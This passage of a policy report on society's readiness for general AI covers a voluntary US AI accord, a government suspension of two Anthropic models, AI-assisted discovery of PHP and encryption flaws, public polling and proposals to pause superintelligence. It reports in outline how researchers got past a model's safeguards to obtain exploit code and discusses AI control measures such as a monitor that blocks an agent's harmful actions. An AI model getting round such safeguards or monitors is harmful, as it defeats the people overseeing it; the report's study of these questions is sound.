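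The United States has moved much faster, but its national rules have no legal force. On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, have a team check that the controls work, and undergo board reviews and outside audits.

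The companies met officials on December 3 to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Their boards "will aim" to review compliance by the same date. If the companies meet these deadlines, the accord will have gone from signature to working standards in four months, which is shorter than Europe's latest delay.

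It is too early to say whether the companies will keep to those dates. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the new federal task force has no stated role in enforcing them, and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation. The commitments announced on December 3 also don't give auditors the right to see all the evidence or publish their findings.

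Companies can change their voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Zvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who complains that the company's latest safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it money, such as delaying its Mythos model, so its promises aren't worthless. But competition with five other companies gives it a reason to weaken them.

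California has a binding law, SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion, about a million times that fine.

A legislature could make the accord's audits compulsory within a year or two, since banks and drug companies already undergo much more intrusive inspection. Requiring developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it would be harder, because they can't yet do so. The law would either ban the most capable models or accept weaker evidence.

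### Switching off a model

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Anthropic had released them on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos, for defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12 and barred every foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

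The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then tested whether eight other models could produce the same exploit, and all of them could, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

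Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but it also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which reportedly issued the order.

The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted all the restrictions on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests. The restrictions had affected users including the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

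The legal basis was unclear throughout, because the government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain foreign sales. Officials had often used this power to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

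The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a commercial model quickly, but weaker evidence that it can tell when to do so. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a way to rate jailbreaks on four things: how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could find the technique.

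A clear law and an agreed scale could be ready soon. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. But an order like this works only on a model that runs on its developer's computers. Nextgov reports that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show similar cyber abilities, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. The order also covered only foreign nationals, so it alone wouldn't have stopped American staff from using a dangerous model inside the company.

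### Patching PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers who rank them among the most severe in software history.

The developers had known about the underlying problem for two years. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, people had judged it too complex to exploit. One researcher said an attacker could not have used it, "at least, not a human one". In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif built a working attack with the help of an OpenAI model.

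PHP had about eleven weeks between that discovery and the release of the fix, but ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that details leaked two days early and one company released its own patch ahead of time. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions afterwards. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice.

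Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because of how companies responded. Cloudflare had put protections in place about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several other companies that helped build defences.

The attack was also difficult, because an attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP a server was running to take control of it. Some experts therefore think the threat was overblown. They may be right about October, but the developers had relied on similar reasoning when they left the problem alone in 2024. A more capable model could make the remaining steps easy too.

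The weakest part of the system was maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Many websites run versions too old to normally get fixes. Tom's Hardware puts the share at 73%, while Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* says just over a third had no official patch on the first day. The developers released basic fixes for some older versions, but by one estimate more than 800,000 servers will never get one.

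Governments or large companies could easily afford to improve this by paying for fifty more maintainers. Getting the owners of forgotten websites to update them would be much harder, and general systems that find flaws faster will leave less time to do it.

### Replacing encryption

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore started looking for replacement encryption methods, called post-quantum cryptography, in 2016 and published the first ones in 2024.

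On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption while testing unreleased models. WAM's *OpenAI, Anthropic identify weaknesses in current encryption protocols* (2026) reports that the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to make public. They have kept the details secret. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. Qazinform's *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover weaknesses in internet encryption* says both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years.

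Governments were partly ready for this because they had been preparing for quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned methods in current use. But he also said that 70% of internet traffic in Britain already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing the old ones.

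The switch is further from complete than the 70% figure suggests. A few browser makers and cloud companies carry most web traffic, so their updates protect a lot of it at once. Equipment takes longer to switch. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, so its owners will have to replace it. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27% of companies are on course to upgrade in good time.

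The official deadlines are years away. An executive order this year moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain wants its most important systems to switch by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. Whitehouse considers that soon enough, but LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that the opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said waiting until 2031 was "too long". Outsiders can't easily judge who is right while the details are secret. But an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a way to break the encryption, so each year of delay adds to the risk for information that must stay secret for decades.

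The new standards may also need to be replaced. On November 30 Anthropic published a separate result about the mathematics behind two of them. Outside cryptographers said the result was very far from a practical attack, but Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. To prepare for that possibility, agencies also advise "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one method for another without rebuilding everything around it. If general systems keep finding weaknesses, the ability to switch quickly will matter more than having chosen the right method in 2024.

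The response also depended on who found the weaknesses. Both companies reported them and kept the methods secret. A criminal group or hostile government with a comparable model would not have done that, and its victims might have learned of the weaknesses only after a theft.

### Supporting people if wages fall

Unemployment insurance was designed for people who lose one job and soon find another. In most American states it lasts up to 26 weeks and replaces roughly half of a typical worker's wage. If general systems pushed down wages in most occupations, many people, including some who still had jobs, would need support for much longer.

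Tax systems would be under strain at the same time. Income tax and social security contributions make up about half of government revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from wages. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, labour's share of income eventually falls towards zero, so a government that still taxed mainly wages would collect a tiny share of the economy's output.

To see what a government could do, suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. Wages then fall by half, to 30. The government wants to keep its revenue at 24 and also give workers back half of what they lost, which costs another 15. It needs 39, but the wage tax now brings in only 9.

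| After wages fall to 30 | Capital income | Tax rate on capital needed to raise the other 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 100 | 70 | 43% |
| Output doubles to 200 | 170 | 18% |

The government could pay for generous support with a slightly higher tax on capital if AI doubled the size of the economy, but it would have to nearly triple the tax rate if AI mostly moved income from workers to owners. Nobody can reliably forecast growth, so it is unclear how hard the support would be to afford.

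Economists have started to work out which taxes would suit such an economy. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments could at first rely more on taxing what people buy. If AI systems used a growing share of resources themselves, those taxes would no longer raise enough, because they wouldn't cover the resources AI systems used. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems, at a rate low enough to let them keep growing. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Aran Nayebi (2025) estimates that AI would need to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to pay for a basic income worth 11% of GDP, or roughly $10,000 a year for each American. If the public's share of AI profits rose from 15% to about 33%, AI would need to be only three times as productive. These figures come from a very simplified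 model, but they suggest that ownership and tax matter about as much as the technology.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of governments' ability to get money to people. The US government sent out its first direct payments within about three weeks of passing the law. In March 2020, Britain announced a scheme to pay the wages of idle workers, which opened a month later and eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. So rich countries can get money to most of their people quickly. They also make expensive mistakes when they hurry. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion of the emergency unemployment benefits.

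But governments borrowed most of that money and expected to stop paying once people went back to work. Permanent support would need a permanent source of revenue, which some countries would find much harder to raise than others. The United States could tax the AI companies and data centres in the country. The Philippines, where over a million people work in call centres and similar services, could lose those wages to AI systems running in another country. It could tax purchases from foreign AI companies, but its people would have less money to spend.

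None of this depends on unsolved science. A government could write the law now and have it take effect only if wages fell by a stated amount, just as some benefits already rise with unemployment.

### Agreements between governments

One country's rules can't control a model that a company in another country has built. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel reviews evidence on non-military AI and doesn't recommend policies. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can help governments agree on the facts, but it has no power over developers.

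The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the leading models. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed an important danger, but it was one sentence long, and neither side can check that the other is following it. Officials from both countries also met in July 2026, and the Chinese side reportedly defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The United States accuses Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The two governments are at least talking, though so far more about commercial rivalry than about shared dangers.

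Cooperation is easier between allies. Britain's cyber agency was able to confirm the encryption discovery within a day of the NSA's warning, which suggests the two countries share such findings quickly. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to press for international guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami and during Britain's presidency of the group next year, according to LBC. But the June order cut off British and Canadian users along with everyone else, so cooperation between allies still depends on what Washington decides at the time.

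Rival countries would want to verify any agreement that limited the AI they could build. Inspectors could probably count the chips in large data centres, as they count missiles, because the centres use too much electricity to hide easily. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a country that kept to a fixed limit on chips could do at least 64 times as much with them after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or inspect the models directly, using tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests.

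## What the public understands

In a democracy, better audits, tax laws and emergency procedures need political support, which depends a lot on what voters understand about AI. Many voters also ask chatbots for advice about their health, work and money. It might help them to know how chatbots work, when to rely on them, or how fast AI is changing and what people can still do about it. Surveys have mostly tested people on how chatbots work, which is probably the least important of the three.

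### What people need to know

The argument for teaching people how a chatbot works is that it helps them predict how it will fail. Someone who knows that a chatbot composes each answer from patterns in text, rather than copying it from a reference work, can see that a court case it cites with a name and a date might not exist. The argument against is that people drive cars without understanding engines. YouGov (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who argues that people can use a large language model without knowing what "LLM" stands for.

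Knowing when to rely on a chatbot is more directly useful, because people face that decision every time they use one. It is also harder to teach, since a model that can prove a famous theorem may miscount coffee mugs in a picture, and any list of its weaknesses will soon be out of date.

People need to know how fast AI is changing and what choices are available mainly as voters and workers. A student choosing a degree needs some idea of what machines may be able to do in four years. A voter who thinks nobody can influence AI has no reason to ask a candidate about it. It is reasonable to expect the public to know roughly what AI can already do, but not when general systems will take over most work, because experts disagree about that date by more than a decade.

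### A database or a script

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. They published their data, which Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed again. One question asked what an AI chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
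| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

Two-thirds of people chose a database or a script. Either would be a narrow machine, much like the Pentium's division table, because somebody would have put in all the answers beforehand. If a chatbot worked this way, comparing it to a calculator would make sense. People who think it does may trust it too much, since a database doesn't normally invent entries. They may also underestimate what it can do, since no database contains a proof that nobody has found yet.

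The survey probably overstates how firmly people hold these beliefs. The four answers add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to guess. When YouGov asked people in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 48% said they weren't sure and 34% got it right.

The survey's "correct" answer is also incomplete. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so people who chose the database were partly right. And "guessing which words should come next" hardly suggests a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so someone could choose that answer and still badly underestimate AI.

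Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how chatbots work. Only 27% of regular users chose the right answer, about the same as everyone else. About half of the public knew that "hallucination" means an AI makes things up, and users did no better than non-users on that question either. Mishra suggests that belief in the database leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but the survey measured beliefs and didn't test whether people checked the answers they got.

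### Confidence and concern

People's ratings of their own knowledge depend heavily on the answers a pollster offers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked, "How much do you feel you know about AI?", 45% chose "a great deal" or "a good amount". Another 34% chose "just some", and many of them might have called themselves "somewhat knowledgeable" if Gallup had asked.

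Americans have become more familiar with AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), based on 5,119 adults surveyed in February, found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 26% in 2022. Pew changed the question's wording slightly this year, but most of the rise came before the change.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. These answers don't show how much people understand, since a person could give any of them while knowing a great deal about AI or nothing.

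Ignorance and science fiction are poor explanations for the concern about AI. Only 8% of people in Pew's February survey thought first of robots or films when asked about AI, while 29% thought of chatbots. In the Searchlight survey, young adults were the most likely to know how AI learns to write, and they are also among the most negative about AI. In Gallup's survey, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. This doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, because young people also have more to lose if entry-level jobs disappear.

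Wording affects the answers to some questions less than others. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled Americans about the pace of AI, and the Los Angeles Times covered the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question that also let people say they weren't sure. On human extinction, an American poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos can be compared with one that the research company Public First ran for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes the first poll. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives Public First's results for Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United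 States, with over 2,000 people in each.

| Poll | What people could say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | A "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 55–65%, depending on the country |

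Adding "not sure" as an answer barely changed the share who think AI is moving too fast, which suggests that most of them hold that view. Much of the large gap between the extinction figures comes from the answer "moderate". On average, about 26% of people in Public First's six countries chose it. Without them, roughly 30% to 40% remain, close to the American 33%.

### What people know about the pace

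People can think AI is moving too fast without knowing how fast it is moving. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring what they know about its pace. In March, a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but the poll doesn't show what they had expected.

Americans still rate AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, such as driving and giving medical or financial advice. The share who say AI is worse at medical advice has fallen by five percentage points, mostly because more people now think it is about as good.

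The right answer depends on which kind of advice people have in mind, because AI has outscored doctors on written cases but done worse than them in simulated consultations. The public may be behind the times, but a question that named the task, the comparison group and the conditions would test their knowledge much better.

Pollsters can fall behind the news too. On November 21, 2026, the day after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. Someone who answered "no" could have missed the news or given the credit to Alpöge, who had guided Claude. YouGov would have learned more by asking whether AI had already solved such a problem.

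### The public and the experts

Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts some of the same questions in 2024, and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

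The experts' answers are not necessarily correct. Pew recruited these experts from AI conferences. They know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them authorities on employment, and many of them earn their living from AI. Their answers also predate the breakthroughs of 2026, and some prominent researchers are now more alarmed than most of the public.

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people expected much slower AI progress than its panel of experts did. So the public seems more worried than experts about where AI is going, but expects it to take longer to get there. Concern alone might not lead people to prepare, because a worried person who thinks there are decades left can reasonably wait.

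Many people also doubt that there is a choice to make. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans separately about expert-level and superhuman AI. Most wanted a pause, but a majority still expected someone to develop superhuman AI. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that AI would evolve and that he couldn't control it.

People who do want to influence AI face trade-offs that polls rarely ask them to make. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 Americans in which people generally preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both wishes could be met if China slowed down too, but the results don't show which one people would give up if it didn't.

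### "Single-task" and "Super Intelligence"

Some of the confusion comes from the words journalists and governments use. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sorts AI into three stages: artificial narrow intelligence, which means "today's single-task systems", then human-equivalent AGI, then superintelligence. This scheme, which introductory pages often use, has no place for a system like GPT-5, which does many kinds of work but falls short of a person at some of them. Writers who don't want to call GPT-5 AGI therefore put it in the same narrow category as a chess engine.

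The US government has made the opposite mistake. On September 29, 2026, the day technology executives signed the White House accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and public statements. According to the order's first section, printed with the rest of the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, current systems do far more than automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence". That is a fair description of the best general systems. It is also a fair criticism of the term "artificial intelligence", which covers both Claude and a spam filter.

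But the order gives the new name to everything the law already calls AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, that includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. Both a program that recommends films and Stockfish could therefore be "Super Intelligence". The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition that better fits the abilities it describes.

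A week before Trump signed the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already meant hypothetical machines that outperform people across a broad range of tasks. Using the same name for AI in general makes sentences ambiguous. If an agency says it uses Super Intelligence to sort applications, readers can't tell whether it has bought a simple ranking program or a general model. Someone who learned the term from the government might also think that a ban on superintelligence would cover spam filters.

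The name "super intelligence" has not caught on yet. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that people in all 50 states searched Google more for "artificial intelligence" in November, and that Fox News and the Wall Street Journal still use that term.

CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people had no clear words for how chatbots process information, so they talked about "thinking" and "reading". Unlike "database", these words at least suggest that a chatbot can get an answer wrong, but they may also lead people to expect the sort of mistakes a person would make.

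### Teaching people about AI

Courses can teach people facts about AI. Kong, Cheung and Zhang (2021) evaluated a course for 120 university students from a range of subjects and found that the students understood the main concepts better afterwards. But they had chosen to take part, and a better score on a test of concepts doesn't show that someone will use a chatbot more sensibly.

Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested whether teaching students about ChatGPT makes them less likely to accept its mistakes in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They gave a randomly chosen group of high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time.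 Reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make students more likely to ignore correct suggestions.

That side effect matters because most of a good chatbot's answers are right. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. If a lesson helps people catch two more of the ten errors but also makes them reject a tenth of the correct answers, they lose nine good answers to avoid two bad ones. This could still be worthwhile if rejecting an answer just means spending a minute checking it, but not if it means going without the right medicine.

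Knowing more about AI may make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. People generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who scored higher on AI literacy judged their own results less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that taking a course on AI would make people judge their results less accurately.

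One short text is a weak test of whether teaching helps, and a longer course with practice and feedback might help much more. Research on AI literacy needs as many trials as there have been of calculators in schools, with adults as well as students. Researchers should plant errors in a chatbot's advice on several kinds of task, then count both the errors people catch and the good advice they reject. They would also have to retest the same people months later with a newer model, because a lesson about which mistakes to expect may not apply to the next release.

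## Whether building general systems should wait

If neither institutions nor the public are ready for general systems, an obvious answer is to stop building them until they are. Some people would rather build safer kinds of AI, prepare while development continues, or release systems and fix what goes wrong. Supporters of these approaches disagree about how dangerous general systems are, whether governments could enforce a ban, and what would be lost by waiting.

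### Wait until people are ready

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad consensus among scientists that it can be built safely and kept under control, and strong support from the public. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The argument for waiting has four premises:

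1. Superintelligence could do harm that nobody can undo, including human extinction.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control it.
3. Scientists and governments would use the extra time to get ready.
4. Governments can stop everyone from building it in the meantime.

Premise 1 is uncertain, but it only has to be likely enough to make waiting worthwhile. Few researchers would deny premise 2. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

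The Statement's two conditions concern readiness, but nobody has said what share of scientists makes a consensus or how small the remaining risk must be. Zvi, who signed the Statement, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk needs to be far lower than it is now but not zero. It is also unclear which systems the ban would cover. The Statement describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says "most". A model that beats everyone at most office work but can't learn a new job over several months would be banned only under the press release's definition.

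The condition about public support is some way from being met, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, which would probably come first, 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and 17% never wanted it built. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

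The institute campaigns for limits on AI and gave respondents short descriptions of the technology before asking about it, so an independent poll would be better evidence. Its president, Max Tegmark, also overstated the results when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible" as an opponent of a race. But other pollsters have found similar majorities who think AI is developing too fast.

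Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligent AI, with no conditions for lifting it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose one. Their bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a way to review models. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law.

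Its definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one, and closer to AGI. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this covers models already on sale.

The most detailed plan for waiting is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its year-by-year scenario, known as Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The planners expect to find about 98.5%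 of these chips, since most are in data centres too big to hide.

AI would keep improving, but only up to a limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and have those systems work on making superintelligence safe. Waiting much longer would also be risky, because treaties tend to collapse eventually, and a country that had hidden the other 1.5% of the chips might build superintelligence after a decade or more.

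Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told them that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He prefers the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### If the deal breaks down

If the Plan A agreement broke down, the result could be more dangerous than having no agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world would keep adding chips during the pause, so computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, or less than a day if it failed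 in 2040.

The planners' answer is to let each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either government could act quickly. Forethought doubts that a government would act. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. The victim would lose its own data centres too, along with most of an economy that had come to depend on AI, and the cheat might already have copied its best model somewhere safe.

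This is a serious problem for Plan A, but a smaller one for waiting in general. Governments could instead stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting that way, because it is easier to add data centres later than to persuade people to destroy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation used in training.

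Every version of the proposal to wait depends on China agreeing. Alexander argues that China might agree, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Forethought worries about that tie because it thinks China would be much better placed to win if the race resumed.

Even a pause that everyone obeyed would achieve little if nobody used it to prepare. PHP's developers left a known flaw unfixed for two years, whereas governments had set deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption and were partly ready when AI found weaknesses in it. Sanders and Casar's pause would end only when the new regulator was working, so AI companies would have a reason to help set up the regulator, and people who want the pause to last would have a reason to obstruct it.

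### Build tools instead

Many people who signed the Statement want AI to cure diseases but see no need for superintelligence. In a press release, Hardin calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in areas such as health, energy and education. If such tools could deliver most of the benefits, humanity would lose much less by giving up superintelligence.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it does one job and takes no actions of its own. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and capable, but people decide what to do with the answers. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these, but wants to stop developers from building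 systems that have all three properties to a high degree.

Aguirre would allow some general systems. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay, he defines "Tool AI" to include general systems that perform at about an average human level, as long as people have "guaranteed control". That condition is demanding because nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a capable general system.

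Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent and general but not autonomous. One part of the system would form theories to explain what it has observed. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Its developers would train it to explain the world rather than to pursue goals in it.

Scientist AI could also restrain other systems. Suppose an agent managing a company's shipping is about to cancel a contract. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that cancelling would cause serious harm, and a separate program would block the cancellation if the estimate was above a limit that people had set. The agent could still do harm if the estimate was too low.

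Tools that only answer questions can't do much of the most valuable work on their own. To find a drug, someone has to choose experiments, order materials and change the plan when results are poor. An agent could keep doing all this through the night, but with a tool, a scientist would have to carry out each suggestion. The delay matters less in medicine, where clinical trials limit the speed of progress, than in running a company, where a competitor with an agent could move much faster.

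Scientist AI would be more useful than a set of narrow machines because it could advise on anything. But a programmer could easily turn it into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it for the best next step, carries out that step, reports the result and asks again. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than find a loop like that. Building tools therefore doesn't avoid the enforcement problem, because someone would still have to stop people from adding autonomy.

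### Prepare while building

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think there is a serious chance that AI far smarter than people will arrive within a decade, and they ask what has to be done before it does. Later AI systems could do some of the preparation. A question about tax design that would take economists five years might take such a system a week, so it could make sense to leave the question until those systems exist.

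*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that MacAskill and Moorhouse's "grand challenges" can't all wait, however. New biological weapons, for example, could arrive before any AI that people trust to defend against them. Other solutions only work in advance. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner of a race would have little reason to share it afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start now on several tasks:

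- Spread data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keep the best AI available to many users.
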